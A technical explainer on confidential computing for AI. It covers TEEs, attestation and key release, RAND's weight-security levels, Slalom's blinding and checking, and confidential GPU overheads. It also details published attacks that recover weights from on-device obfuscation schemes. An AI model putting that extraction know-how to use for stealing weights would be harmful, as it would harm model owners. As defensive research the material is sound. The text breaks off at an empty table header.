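# Trusted execution environments and confidential computing for protecting AI models and data

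## What the hardware protects, and from whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer. The operating system and the people who run the machine should be unable to read or alter its contents. Confidential computing protects data while a processor works on it, by running the computation inside a TEE that can also prove to outsiders what code it holds. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry group's statement of terms, does not limit the idea to a particular place or chip. A TEE can be in a rented server, a user's own device or a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI.

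Confidential computing has two uses for AI. A company can run its model on machines it does not own without handing over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A customer can also send the model private text without the server's owner seeing it. The weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

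### The gap, and the three parties

Ordinary encryption protects data on disk and on the network, but not while the processor is using it. Running a model consists largely of multiplying matrices, and the processor needs the actual values to do that. An ordinary server therefore decrypts the weights and the prompt and holds both in memory as plaintext. Anyone who controls the hypervisor, the host software that creates and schedules virtual machines, can read them. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) says that cloud companies can read the memory of their customers' virtual machines without any restriction.

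Homomorphic encryption would in principle close the gap, because it computes on data without decrypting it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes it as still too immature for the scale and speed AI models need.

The same paper names three parties. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner, who supplies the prompts, wants the same protection for the prompts and answers. The operator controls the machine, its hypervisor and its building, and wants to assure the others that it can see neither the model nor the data. These roles can overlap. When a developer installs its model in a bank's data centre, the bank is both data owner and operator, so only the weights need hiding. If a model has dangerous capabilities, its owner may also want to prevent its own staff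 from accessing the weights directly.

A TEE does not by itself keep prompts from the model owner. The model owner normally supplies the code that runs inside the TEE, and that code reads every prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the data owner is still trusting the model owner unless the data owner can audit the code and confirm that it neither logs nor copies the prompts.

### From start-up to key release

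The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment in which outsiders cannot view the data, change the data or change the code. Server chips provide much of this protection by encrypting memory. The processor decrypts data as it arrives from the memory chips and encrypts the results before sending them back, using a key specific to that workload. A TEE is called an enclave if it holds all or part of one program, and a confidential virtual machine if it holds a whole virtual machine, including the operating system.

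Isolation alone does little for a remote client, who cannot see whether the server has a TEE. Measurement and attestation address this problem. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE, so any change to the software changes the hash. An attestation is a report that contains the measurement and is signed with a key held by the hardware.

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes a prototype in which an encrypted model makes inferences on sample health data. Such a system handles a request as follows.

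1. The operator's host software copies the program into memory and hands it to the TEE. The hardware hashes what it receives, which gives the measurement.
2. The TEE produces a report containing the measurement, the processor model and the firmware version. The report can also carry a key for setting up an encrypted connection. The hardware signs it. On Intel's TDX chips a separate Intel enclave on the same host does the signing, with a key that Intel's certificates cover.
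3. The client, or a verification service acting for it, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer's root key to confirm that the chip is genuine. It checks that the firmware is current and the protection switched on. Then it compares the measurement with the value it expects.
4. If everything matches, the model owner's key service sends the key that decrypts the weights. This is key release. The client sends its prompt over the encrypted connection on the same condition.

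The order matters because the program loads unencrypted, as ANSSI notes, so the host could read any secret stored in it. NVIDIA prescribes the same order for its own software, with model keys released after verification. The client also needs to check both the signature and the measurement, because a valid signature without the right measurement shows only that a genuine TEE exists somewhere, perhaps running an attacker's code.

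In practice, the measurement is the harder part to get right. It covers only the memory present at launch, and the host can later add pages that don't appear in any report. The usual remedy is a chain in which a small, carefully reviewed program verifies the next piece of software before running it, and so on up to the program that serves the model. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud company's confidential virtual machines let a customer verify the whole chain. The cloud company often supplies the first firmware without offering it for review, and verification usually stops at the operating system's kernel, so it doesn't cover the program that handles the data. Customers who rent bare-metal machines can build the full chain, but this takes expert engineering.

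Key release can also be unsafe even when the check succeeds. If the cloud company runs the key service, the customer must again trust that company. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an administrator of Kubernetes, software that clouds use to deploy programs, can open a command session with full privileges inside a running confidential virtual machine. Its design releases keys only to the measured application and disables memory dumps in the guest system.

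### The hardware families

The table draws on ANSSI and on Schambach and colleagues. The GPU row also draws on RAND and on NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*.

| Hardware | Unit protected | Who is shut out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | An enclave: one program or part of one | Host operating system, hypervisor, the rest of the application | Developers must split the program or add a compatibility layer; slow for memory-heavy work; poor fit with GPUs |
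| Arm TrustZone | A separate "secure world" on the chip | The device's normal operating system and apps | No remote attestation of the code inside |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Hypervisor, host system, other virtual machines | The entire guest operating system needs trusting, and often the cloud's boot firmware |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | As for SEV-SNP | As for SEV-SNP; attestation also depends on Intel's signing enclave |
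| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine | As for SEV-SNP | The entire guest operating system needs trusting |
| NVIDIA GPU mode (H100 and later) | GPU memory and registers, plus the link to the processor | Host system and infrastructure administrators | Works alongside a processor TEE and shares its weaknesses; no physical protection as of 2024 |

The main choice is between an enclave, which contains less code to review, and a confidential virtual machine, which is more convenient because it runs existing software unchanged and can include a GPU. Cloud companies have moved towards confidential virtual machines for this convenience. According to ANSSI, none of the Intel, AMD or Arm server designs had gone through an evaluation under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. Buyers therefore rely on the manufacturers' documentation and the work of outside researchers.

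### What the guarantee leaves out

ANSSI distinguishes four attackers: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or its supply chain. Ordinary virtual machines should already protect against the other customer, and a TEE adds a layer of protection. TEEs are designed primarily to stop the malicious administrator. ANSSI says the chipmakers explicitly exclude physical attackers and the supply chain from their threat models. Excluding physical attackers is a problem for anyone worried about the cloud company itself, because the company that employs the administrators also owns the building where the servers are kept.

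Sources disagree about physical attacks, which can easily mislead a buyer. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts basic ones as in scope, including monitoring the memory bus and plugging attack devices into a port, and excludes only long or invasive work such as probing a chip with an electron microscope. Schambach and colleagues list memory probing among the attacks their system should withstand, although it runs on Intel TDX. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a 2026 guide, repeats a digital-asset firm's statement that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The chipmakers' exclusions should take precedence, since the chipmakers know what they built. Hardware attacks have already leaked signing keys, and anyone who holds such a key can forge the report that the whole procedure depends on.

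Most side channels also fall outside the guarantee. A side channel leaks information through timing, memory access patterns, power use or similar effects. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that does one operation for each 0 in a secret key and two for each 1. Someone measuring the chip's power use can work out the key without seeing the protected memory. To remove this signal, the programmer has to add a dummy operation for each 0. ANSSI reports that chipmakers do not consider several known channels solved, including cache probing, page-level access patterns and performance counters.

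A TEE does not fix the code inside it, so a weak password or a database flaw is as exploitable there as anywhere else. A hostile host adds further risk, because operating systems are normally designed on the assumption that the hardware beneath them works correctly, and a malicious hypervisor can feed them false device data or unexpected interrupts. A TEE also cannot stop the operator from switching the machine off.

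A model can also leak through its ordinary answers. An attacker who sends enough queries may reconstruct the weights (model extraction) or train an imitation on the outputs (distillation). Memory encryption does not prevent either attack, because the attacker uses the service as intended. RAND lists both as separate attack vectors and proposes other defenses against them, namely limiting how fast one account can query, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and making small random changes to outputs.

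ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is worth enabling as an extra layer but cannot protect data from a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises users who distrust their cloud provider to find one they trust or run their own hardware under physical guard. This is a harsh verdict on a technology sold for exactly this case, but it is close to the Confidential Computing Consortium's own stated goal. The consortium aims to ensure that reading a TEE's contents is not "economically or logically viable", and concedes that states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently.

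### RAND's five security levels

Whether a deployment is secure enough depends on the attacker. The scale most often used for AI comes from a 2024 RAND report, which defines five cumulative security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights.

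| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Best-effort encryption, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Storage on servers only, with strong encryption |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Access only through interfaces that make copying hard |
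| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, or a sealed device that runs the model but cannot output its weights |

RAND first includes confidential computing at SL4, with the qualification "when available", and sets three conditions. The TEE must protect against physical attack, which GPU TEEs did not do at the time. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated in the TEE and stay there. The TEE must run only prespecified, audited and signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response.

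Few current products would meet a strict reading of these conditions. A chip whose maker excludes physical attacks from its threat model cannot meet the physical condition by itself, so the building's security has to provide the missing protection. RAND's SL4 includes guards, logged entry and a ban on devices near the machines, but these help only if the model owner can rely on whoever runs the building. The condition on keys is also stricter than common practice. Usually, a service outside the TEE holds the key and sends it in, which lets a workload move between machines. Schambach and colleagues run the key service in its own TEE, which meets the purpose of the condition but not its wording.

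The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, but RAND described it as not yet ready for production in mid-2024. The experts agreed much less about defending against the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote that SL5, the highest security level, was "currently not possible".

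RAND has since extended the work. One report sketches ways to make developers comply, from government-enforced standards to an industry body that certifies firms. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) addresses AI systems of every kind, and its *Baseline Security Controls* include processing data in a secure enclave. The 2024 report reserved this measure for defence against intelligence agencies and attached conditions that the guide omits. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to know-how, which a person can give away in a single conversation and which no TEE can contain.

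The largest change concerns SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) says that operators can now use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running trained models. The design relies on strict partitioning, data links that physically allow traffic in only one direction, and mathematically verified protocols. It also requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not general commercial use.

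## Splitting a model between an enclave and an untrusted GPU

Splitting a model makes sense when the TEE is too small or too slow to run all of it and the fast GPU beside it is untrusted, as on early SGX servers. Ohrimenko et al. (2016) and Chiron (2018) ran machine learning wholly inside SGX enclaves, but processors at the time reserved only 128 MB of memory for enclaves. A larger program has to keep moving encrypted pages in and out of that memory, which slows it severely. VGG16, a standard image-recognition network of the period, takes up about 500 MB.

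Server TEEs now protect many gigabytes of memory, and deployments that can use confidential GPUs don't need to split the model. Phones and many laptops still lack these options. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) puts the protected memory of Arm TrustZone at 16 to 64 MB. Developers want to run models on these devices because local processing keeps the user's data private, responds quickly and saves bandwidth. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on the subject and finds that half of the proposed defences address model theft.

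Partial shielding runs part of a model inside the TEE and the rest on the untrusted processor. On a rented server, the customer may need to hide their input from an operator who already has the weights. On a phone, the weights must be hidden from the user, who owns both the device and the input. Researchers have a proven method for hiding the input, but hiding the weights has turned out to be much harder.

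### Slalom: hiding the input and checking the answer

The proven method for splitting a model between an enclave and an untrusted GPU comes from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018). A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, and non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The linear layers take nearly all the time. In VGG16 on a single processor thread, the non-linear steps account for about 1.5% of the computation. Slalom keeps the non-linear steps in the enclave and sends every linear layer to the GPU. The enclave must hide the input from the GPU's owner and detect any wrong answers the GPU returns.

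For a layer with weights W and input x, the procedure is as follows.

1. Slalom converts all inputs and weights to whole numbers by multiplying them by 2⁸ and rounding (quantization). It then does the arithmetic modulo a prime p, so that results wrap around at p. These numbers form a finite field, in which a random mask can be perfectly uniform and subtraction removes it exactly.
2. Before any request arrives, the enclave generates a secret random vector r and computes rW.
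3. When the input arrives, the enclave sends x + r to the GPU. This is blinding. Every value of r is equally likely, so x + r carries no information about x.
4. The GPU returns (x + r)W, which equals xW + rW. The enclave subtracts rW to get its candidate answer, y.
5. The enclave checks y with a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. It holds a secret random vector s and has already computed Ws. If y really equals xW, then y·s must equal x·(Ws).
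6. If the check succeeds, the enclave applies the non-linear step and starts the next layer with a new r. Otherwise it aborts.

As a small example modulo 97, let W have rows (2, 3) and (5, 7), and let x = (4, 1). The enclave has chosen r = (10, 20), so rW is (120, 170), which is (23, 73) modulo 97. The enclave sends x + r = (14, 21) to the GPU, which multiplies it by W and returns (133, 189), or (36, 92) modulo 97. The enclave then subtracts (23, 73) to get (13, 19), which is xW.

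For the check, let s = (3, 8), so Ws = (30, 71). The input side is 4 × 30 + 1 × 71 = 191, or 94 modulo 97. The answer side is 13 × 3 + 19 × 8, which is also 191, or 94. If the GPU had cheated and the enclave had ended up with (13, 20), the answer side would be 199, or 5, and the enclave would abort. A cheat succeeds only if the dot product of the error and s is 0 modulo 97, and the GPU does not know s. If the enclave draws s uniformly from the whole field, the chance of this is at most 1 in 97.

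The check saves work because it replaces a matrix multiplication with two much shorter sums. Once the enclave has stored Ws, it needs only one multiplication for each number in the input and output. The enclave also no longer needs the full weights during a request, which cuts VGG16's memory footprint from 550 MB to 36 MB.

The real system uses p = 2²⁴ − 3 and draws the entries of s from between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. It runs the check twice per layer, so a wrong answer passes with a probability of about 1 in 2⁴⁰. Over a 50-layer network, the chance that the enclave accepts any wrong answer is below 1 in 22 billion. Quantization reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point on the networks tested.

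### What Slalom gained, and what it leaves open

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on an Intel desktop processor with SGX and an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU. They compared its throughput with that of running the entire network in the enclave.

| Network | Speed-up with the integrity check | Speed-up with the check and blinding |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3× | 10.7× |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6× to 14.4× | 4.4× to 9.0× |
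| MobileNet, modified to suit Slalom | 6.4× | 4.1× |
| MobileNet, standard | 3.6× | Not reported |

Slalom reports 6 to 20 times the throughput of running the whole model in the enclave when it protects integrity alone, and 4 to 11 times when it also protects privacy. Standard MobileNet falls below that range because its designers minimised the computation in each layer, so the enclave saves less by checking an answer instead of computing it. The ResNet figures for privacy come from a preliminary version that did the right amount of computation but did not properly construct the values for removing the masks.

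The comparison also makes Slalom look somewhat better than it is. The enclave ran on one thread of a desktop chip, and the unprotected GPU was more than 50 times faster than the enclave. Slalom closes only part of that gap. The privacy figures leave out the time spent computing rW in advance, which takes as much enclave computation as running the layer. Blinding therefore moves the heavy work earlier without reducing it. Tramèr and Boneh recommend this for services whose requests arrive irregularly and need fast processing. The enclave and GPU must also be in the same machine, since a single VGG16 inference moves over 50 MB between them.

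Slalom does not hide the weights from the server, because the GPU needs W in readable form to multiply by it. The enclave can use each r only once, because an observer could subtract two inputs masked with the same r and learn the exact difference between them. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. Training changes the weights after every batch, which makes the stored values of rW and Ws useless, and the weights vary too much in size for such simple rounding.

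### Trying to hide the weights as well

On a phone, the model owner needs to hide the weights from the GPU, which Slalom does not do. Researchers have proposed many schemes for this, and most disguise the weights before sending them to the GPU. The table describes five of these schemes, drawing on Saini and colleagues, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), and *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

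| Scheme | What the TEE runs | How it disguises the other weights | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ (2020) | The last layers | No disguise | The device's owner can read all the earlier layers |
| Soter (2022) | Some middle layers | Multiplies each operation by a secret number | Forged results can pass its integrity check |
| ShadowNet (2023) | Non-linear steps | Shuffles and rescales the network's filters and adds a mask | The GPU receives some information about the mask |
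| TransLinkGuard (2024) | A step that reorders data between layers | Shuffles rows and columns | An attacker can recover the shuffling or a working copy of the model |
| TSQP (2025) | Non-linear steps | Rescales the weights | An attacker can recover a working copy; forged results can pass its integrity check |

These schemes use weak disguises because strong ones require too much computation in the TEE. Suppose the TEE adds a fully random matrix R to the weights W. This hides W well, but for an input X the GPU then returns X(W + R), and the TEE has to subtract XR. As Zhou and colleagues point out, R is as large as W, so computing XR takes as long as computing XW, and the TEE saves no time by offloading the layer.

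Masking the data adds the same overhead. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights, so its TEE must put the data into the matching order without revealing that order. To hide it, the TEE adds noise m to the data before shuffling, and later has to subtract m multiplied by the weight matrix. Saini and colleagues timed this multiplication for one matrix in each layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The matrix takes up 224 MB, and multiplying by it took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over 2 seconds per token across 32 layers. In a full test with a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds.

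Slalom does this preparation in advance, but a language model needs new noise for every layer and every token, so each output token would require more than two seconds of preparation. One shortcut is to store a few noise vectors together with their effects and mix them in new random proportions each time. With ten stored vectors, the overhead per layer fell to 0.23 milliseconds and 0.7 MB, and the wait for the first token fell to 3.61 seconds.

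### Breaking noise that comes from a small set

The shortcut is insecure because mixing a few vectors never produces new noise. Suppose that, in the example modulo 97, the enclave stores only r = (10, 20) and masks each input with a random multiple of it. In every such mask, the second number is twice the first. An observer who doubles the first number of the masked input (14, 21) and subtracts the second cancels the mask and gets 7, the same result as for the true input (4, 1). Storing more vectors only means that the observer has to cancel more of them.

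Saini and colleagues used this to attack a simulation of TransLinkGuard's protocol with ten stored noise vectors. The attacker, who controls everything outside the TEE, first has it mask a vector of zeros slightly more than ten times. The outputs contain only shuffled noise, which the attacker uses to compute a filter that cancels any mask the TEE can produce. Next, the attacker submits a vector with a single 1 in the first position, filters the output and sees where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole shuffling.

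For LLaMA-3 8B, the attack took 14,346 queries and about 6 minutes per layer, using a single-threaded program. A layer of the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 took about 101 minutes. The rebuilt 8B model matched the original's score of 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It ran at 240 tokens per second without the TEE, compared with 18 with it. Storing more noise vectors, or mixing a random subset each time, slowed the attack but did not stop it.

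The result assumes that TransLinkGuard reuses a fixed set of noise, although Saini and colleagues do not list it among the schemes that explicitly store one. They argue that it would need a fixed set to run large models at a usable speed, and their timings support this for small TEEs. A version with fresh noise would resist the attack but would be too slow for conversation.

Soter does use a fixed set, but to detect false results from the GPU. Its TEE hides test inputs with known answers among the real data, and makes each test by combining ten stored vectors. An attacker who watches enough traffic can collect two separate batches and compute the space they have in common, which contains all the tests. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. TSQP uses the same mechanism. Saini and colleagues showed this attack in simulation too, using artificial data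 drawn from a normal distribution instead of a network's real intermediate values.

### Breaking disguises that leave directions intact

Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, targets the disguised weights and does not need reused noise. They showed that seven published schemes, including Soter, TransLinkGuard and TSQP, disguise weights with some combination of four operations that take little compute. The general form is (W + S + L)DΠ, where W is the original weight matrix, S changes a few scattered entries, L adds a low-rank matrix, D rescales the columns, and Π shuffles them.

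None of these operations hides the direction of a column, meaning the ratios between its entries. In the earlier example, the first column of W is (2, 5). Rescaling could turn it into (20, 50), which keeps the ratio of 2 to 5. Shuffling moves the column without changing its entries. S alters too few entries to change the direction of a long column much, and L affects only a few of the hundreds of dimensions in which the column lies.

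Column directions are useful to a thief because most proprietary models on devices are public models that a company has fine-tuned on its own data, and fine-tuning changes each column only slightly. Collapse assumes an attacker who knows the public model, records several disguised versions of the weights as the TEE changes its keys, and has a labelled dataset at most 1% the size of the original training set. The attack has three stages.

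1. It compares the disguised versions with one another to work out how their columns correspond.
2. It uses four aligned versions to isolate and remove L.
3. It matches each recovered column to the public column with the closest direction, corrects its length, and fine-tunes the resulting model on the small set of examples.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using text and image classification tasks. Fine-tuning the public model on the same examples, without the disguised weights, gave an average accuracy of 62.5%. Fine-tuning the victim's actual weights gave 91.1%. Collapse averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% against each of the five published schemes tested and against the general form, so the disguises gave almost no protection. They did not test Soter, whose disguise belongs to the same family.

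Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing keys more often can weaken the protection in such a scheme, although it is normally good practice. Each change gives the attacker another version to compare.

Collapse needs a public model from which the victim model was derived, and it was tested only on fairly small classifiers. The attack on stored noise needs no public model and recovers the shuffling exactly, but it works only if the TEE reuses noise. Training a model from scratch would therefore reduce the risk from Collapse but not from the attack on stored noise.

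### Why Slalom's proof still stands

Both attacks are consistent with what Tramèr and Boneh proved. Their privacy proof requires a secure random number generator to produce a new r for every layer and every request. The masks then fill the whole field and leave no smaller space for an attacker to filter out. Collapse recovers weights, which Slalom gives to the server openly.

Soter's integrity check sends its tests to the GPU, where an attacker can study them, whereas Slalom's keeps s inside the enclave and sends nothing computed from it. Slalom can therefore safely reuse s across layers and requests, although reusing r would be a serious mistake. Reusing s over n checks multiplies the chance of missing an error by at most n.

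Slalom's proof assumes that the enclave's contents stay secret, and hardware attacks on SGX have undermined that assumption. Apart from that weakness, a cloud service that needs to protect only its customers' inputs can rely on Slalom's mathematics if it has the resources for the preparation.

### Proposed repairs

Zhou and colleagues propose an extended scheme that mixes both rows and columns, so that each column the GPU receives combines two originals. Against this scheme, the Collapse attack averaged 62.2%, about what an attacker achieves without the disguised weights. The scheme's running time was similar to that of ArrowCloak, an earlier scheme from 2025. Some information still leaked, since on one sentiment task with a small Qwen model the attacker reached 66.9%, against 51.2% without the weights. Zhou and colleagues tested only the original Collapse, not a version adapted to their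 new scheme. They explicitly make no claim of general security, which is sensible because earlier schemes looked safe until someone designed an attack for them.

Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could send the device batches of single-use noise with its effects already computed. The noise would then meet the conditions of Slalom's proof, but the device would need a network connection, and avoiding that need is one of the main reasons to run the model locally.

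Amulet, by Mao and colleagues, uses a stronger disguise. It multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by dense random matrices, chosen so that the mask on one layer's output cancels against the mask on the next layer's weights. The TEE disguises the model once, then handles only the input and final output of each request, while the GPU does everything in between.

Non-linear steps would normally ruin such masks. For the common step that replaces negative numbers with zero, Amulet converts the mask into a shuffle combined with positive random multipliers. Neither changes any number's sign, so the GPU can apply the step and then restore the original mask. On a laptop, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model and ran 8 to 9 times faster than a model entirely inside the TEE. The largest image network tested needed about three times its normal storage.

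Mao and colleagues present theorems stating that an observer learns nothing about the weights, however many queries they make. The guarantee is weaker in practice because the theorems assume that the TEE draws its masking matrices uniformly from all invertible matrices, whereas Amulet fills them with decimal numbers between −1 and 1. With these masks, a layer with weights ten times larger produces disguised weights ten times larger, so at least the overall scale can leak. Learning the scale is far from recovering the model, and neither of the 2026 attack papers tested Amulet.

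Mao and colleagues note that Amulet does not protect the user's input, since the user owns the device. It also relies on other defences against side channels in the TEE, and it does not prevent an attacker from training an imitation of the model on its ordinary answers.

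## Running the whole model inside a confidential virtual machine and GPU

Instead of splitting a model, an operator can run all of it on a confidential GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to two academic designs. Graviton (2018) altered the GPU's command processor, and HIX (2019) altered the connection between processor and GPU. NVIDIA sold the first commercial version in its Hopper-generation H100 and extended it in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

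The GPU can't provide this protection alone. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) require a processor that supports confidential virtual machines through Intel TDX or AMD SEV. For AMD, they recommend SEV-SNP, which also guards against memory tampering.

### From power-on to the first answer

The steps below combine Gu and colleagues' account of the H100 with the key-release design in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*.

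1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, and the processor measures the software it loads.
2. The operator puts the GPU in confidential mode, which takes effect after a reset. The GPU then runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and a firewall blocks the host from most of its control registers and its protected memory.
3. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees a shared secret with the GPU. On an H100 the two sides derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
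4. An agent in the virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU and sends both to a key broker outside. The broker's verification service can pass the GPU's report to NVIDIA and the processor's to Intel for checking.
5. If both reports pass, the broker sends the key for the weights to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU copies them into its protected memory and decrypts them there.
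7. The server starts accepting prompts. The design does not cover network traffic, so the application has to set up its own encrypted connections.

The broker needs both reports because the weights are readable inside both the virtual machine and the GPU. A genuine GPU attached to a compromised virtual machine would not protect the weights, since the virtual machine decrypts them before the GPU receives them.

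Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register space from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what those fields do.

The combined check is quick. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H200, and their extra check on the application added about 0.015 seconds. These timings are useful, but the test does not demonstrate a complete check. The processor was a pre-production model, so they had to skip part of the verification of its report, and they also skipped GPU measurements that their software didn't recognise.

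### What the H100 encrypts, and what Blackwell adds

The H100 encrypts the data that crosses PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, but Gu and colleagues found some gaps. The contents of the driver's commands were encrypted, but their headers were readable in shared memory, so the host could track which commands were active. Some signals that report a finished task were also unprotected. The researchers could not inspect the closed-source software that moves weights and prompts. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

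Sources conflict on whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, say that the H100's memory is not encrypted and that the memory of Blackwell's B100 is, though they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe weights as encrypted in the B200's memory, but the only encrypted channels they measure are links between devices. NVIDIA's release notes confirm encrypted memory traffic for another Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, which uses external memory chips.

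On the H100, the firewall protects the GPU's memory from the host's software, but the chip package is the only obstacle to reading that memory with a physical probe. A buyer who needs encrypted memory should ask NVIDIA to confirm in writing that the B200 provides it.

Protection of the links between GPUs has improved more clearly. Large models run across several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode for the H100 and H200 to improve performance, so someone who could tap those links could read the traffic. Blackwell encrypts NVLink across up to eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a later system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends the protected area to 72 GPUs.

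Another planned improvement would remove the staging buffer by letting the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link. Both the processor and the GPU would need to support a standard called TDISP. Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that their B200 system did not yet support it.

### What protection costs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. But they compared carefully, running each workload twice on the same B200 server and disks and changing only whether the GPU's confidential mode and the Intel TDX virtual machine were on. With both on, well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, poorly configured inference lost 30 to 40%, and training on eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer.

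Much of the difference comes from how often the processor gives the GPU instructions. Each instruction to run an operation is called a launch, and in confidential mode launches go through an encrypted channel. A launch took 3.45 microseconds (µs) without protection and 15.7 µs with it. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one step of a language model producing text, with 181 launches. A step took 2,644 µs unprotected and 6,358 µs protected. When they recorded all the launches as one graph, which the processor can start with a single instruction, a step took 2,500 µs unprotected and 2,589 µs protected, an increase of less than 4%.

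In the first case, protection added 3,700 µs, but 181 launches at an extra 12 µs each account for only about 2,200 µs of that. The experiment therefore supports the remedy better than it supports the exact formula proposed, in which the added time is the number of launches times 12 µs.

Real serving software rarely records the whole step in a single graph. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, splits its graph at every attention layer and still makes about 185 launches per step. When it handled eight requests at a time, its output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, a loss of a third.

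Another program, SGLang, lost 34 to 39% for a different reason. It normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next step, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread restored the overlap. With this patch, a 72-billion-parameter model showed almost no loss across a range of loads, but the 34 to 39% loss came from an 8-billion-parameter model, whose shorter steps make any fixed delay more noticeable. On a single GPU, though, the patch did cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matches the unprotected speed.

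Using several GPUs also adds overhead that software cannot remove. NVLink encryption reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18%, which matters more when the GPUs communicate more. MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, lost about 3% of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so spreading a model over more GPUs than it needs can be wasteful.

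The loss also depends on the length of the answer. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers, though single runs varied by about 2 percentage points. The loss is therefore likely to exceed the headline figure for services that classify documents or give one-line replies.

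Training has a higher overhead because it involves constant communication between GPUs. In one run, a 41-billion-parameter model trained with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer, well outside the headline range. Loading is also slow, because data reached the protected GPU at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6. At those rates, 100 GB of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of 2. This delay happens once if the weights stay on the GPU, but it would recur each time a system swapped weights in from main memory.

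Other tests give a wider range. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a Google Cloud server for Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym and reported their results in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who had some support from Intel, rented a server from Microsoft's Azure.

| Test | GPU | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
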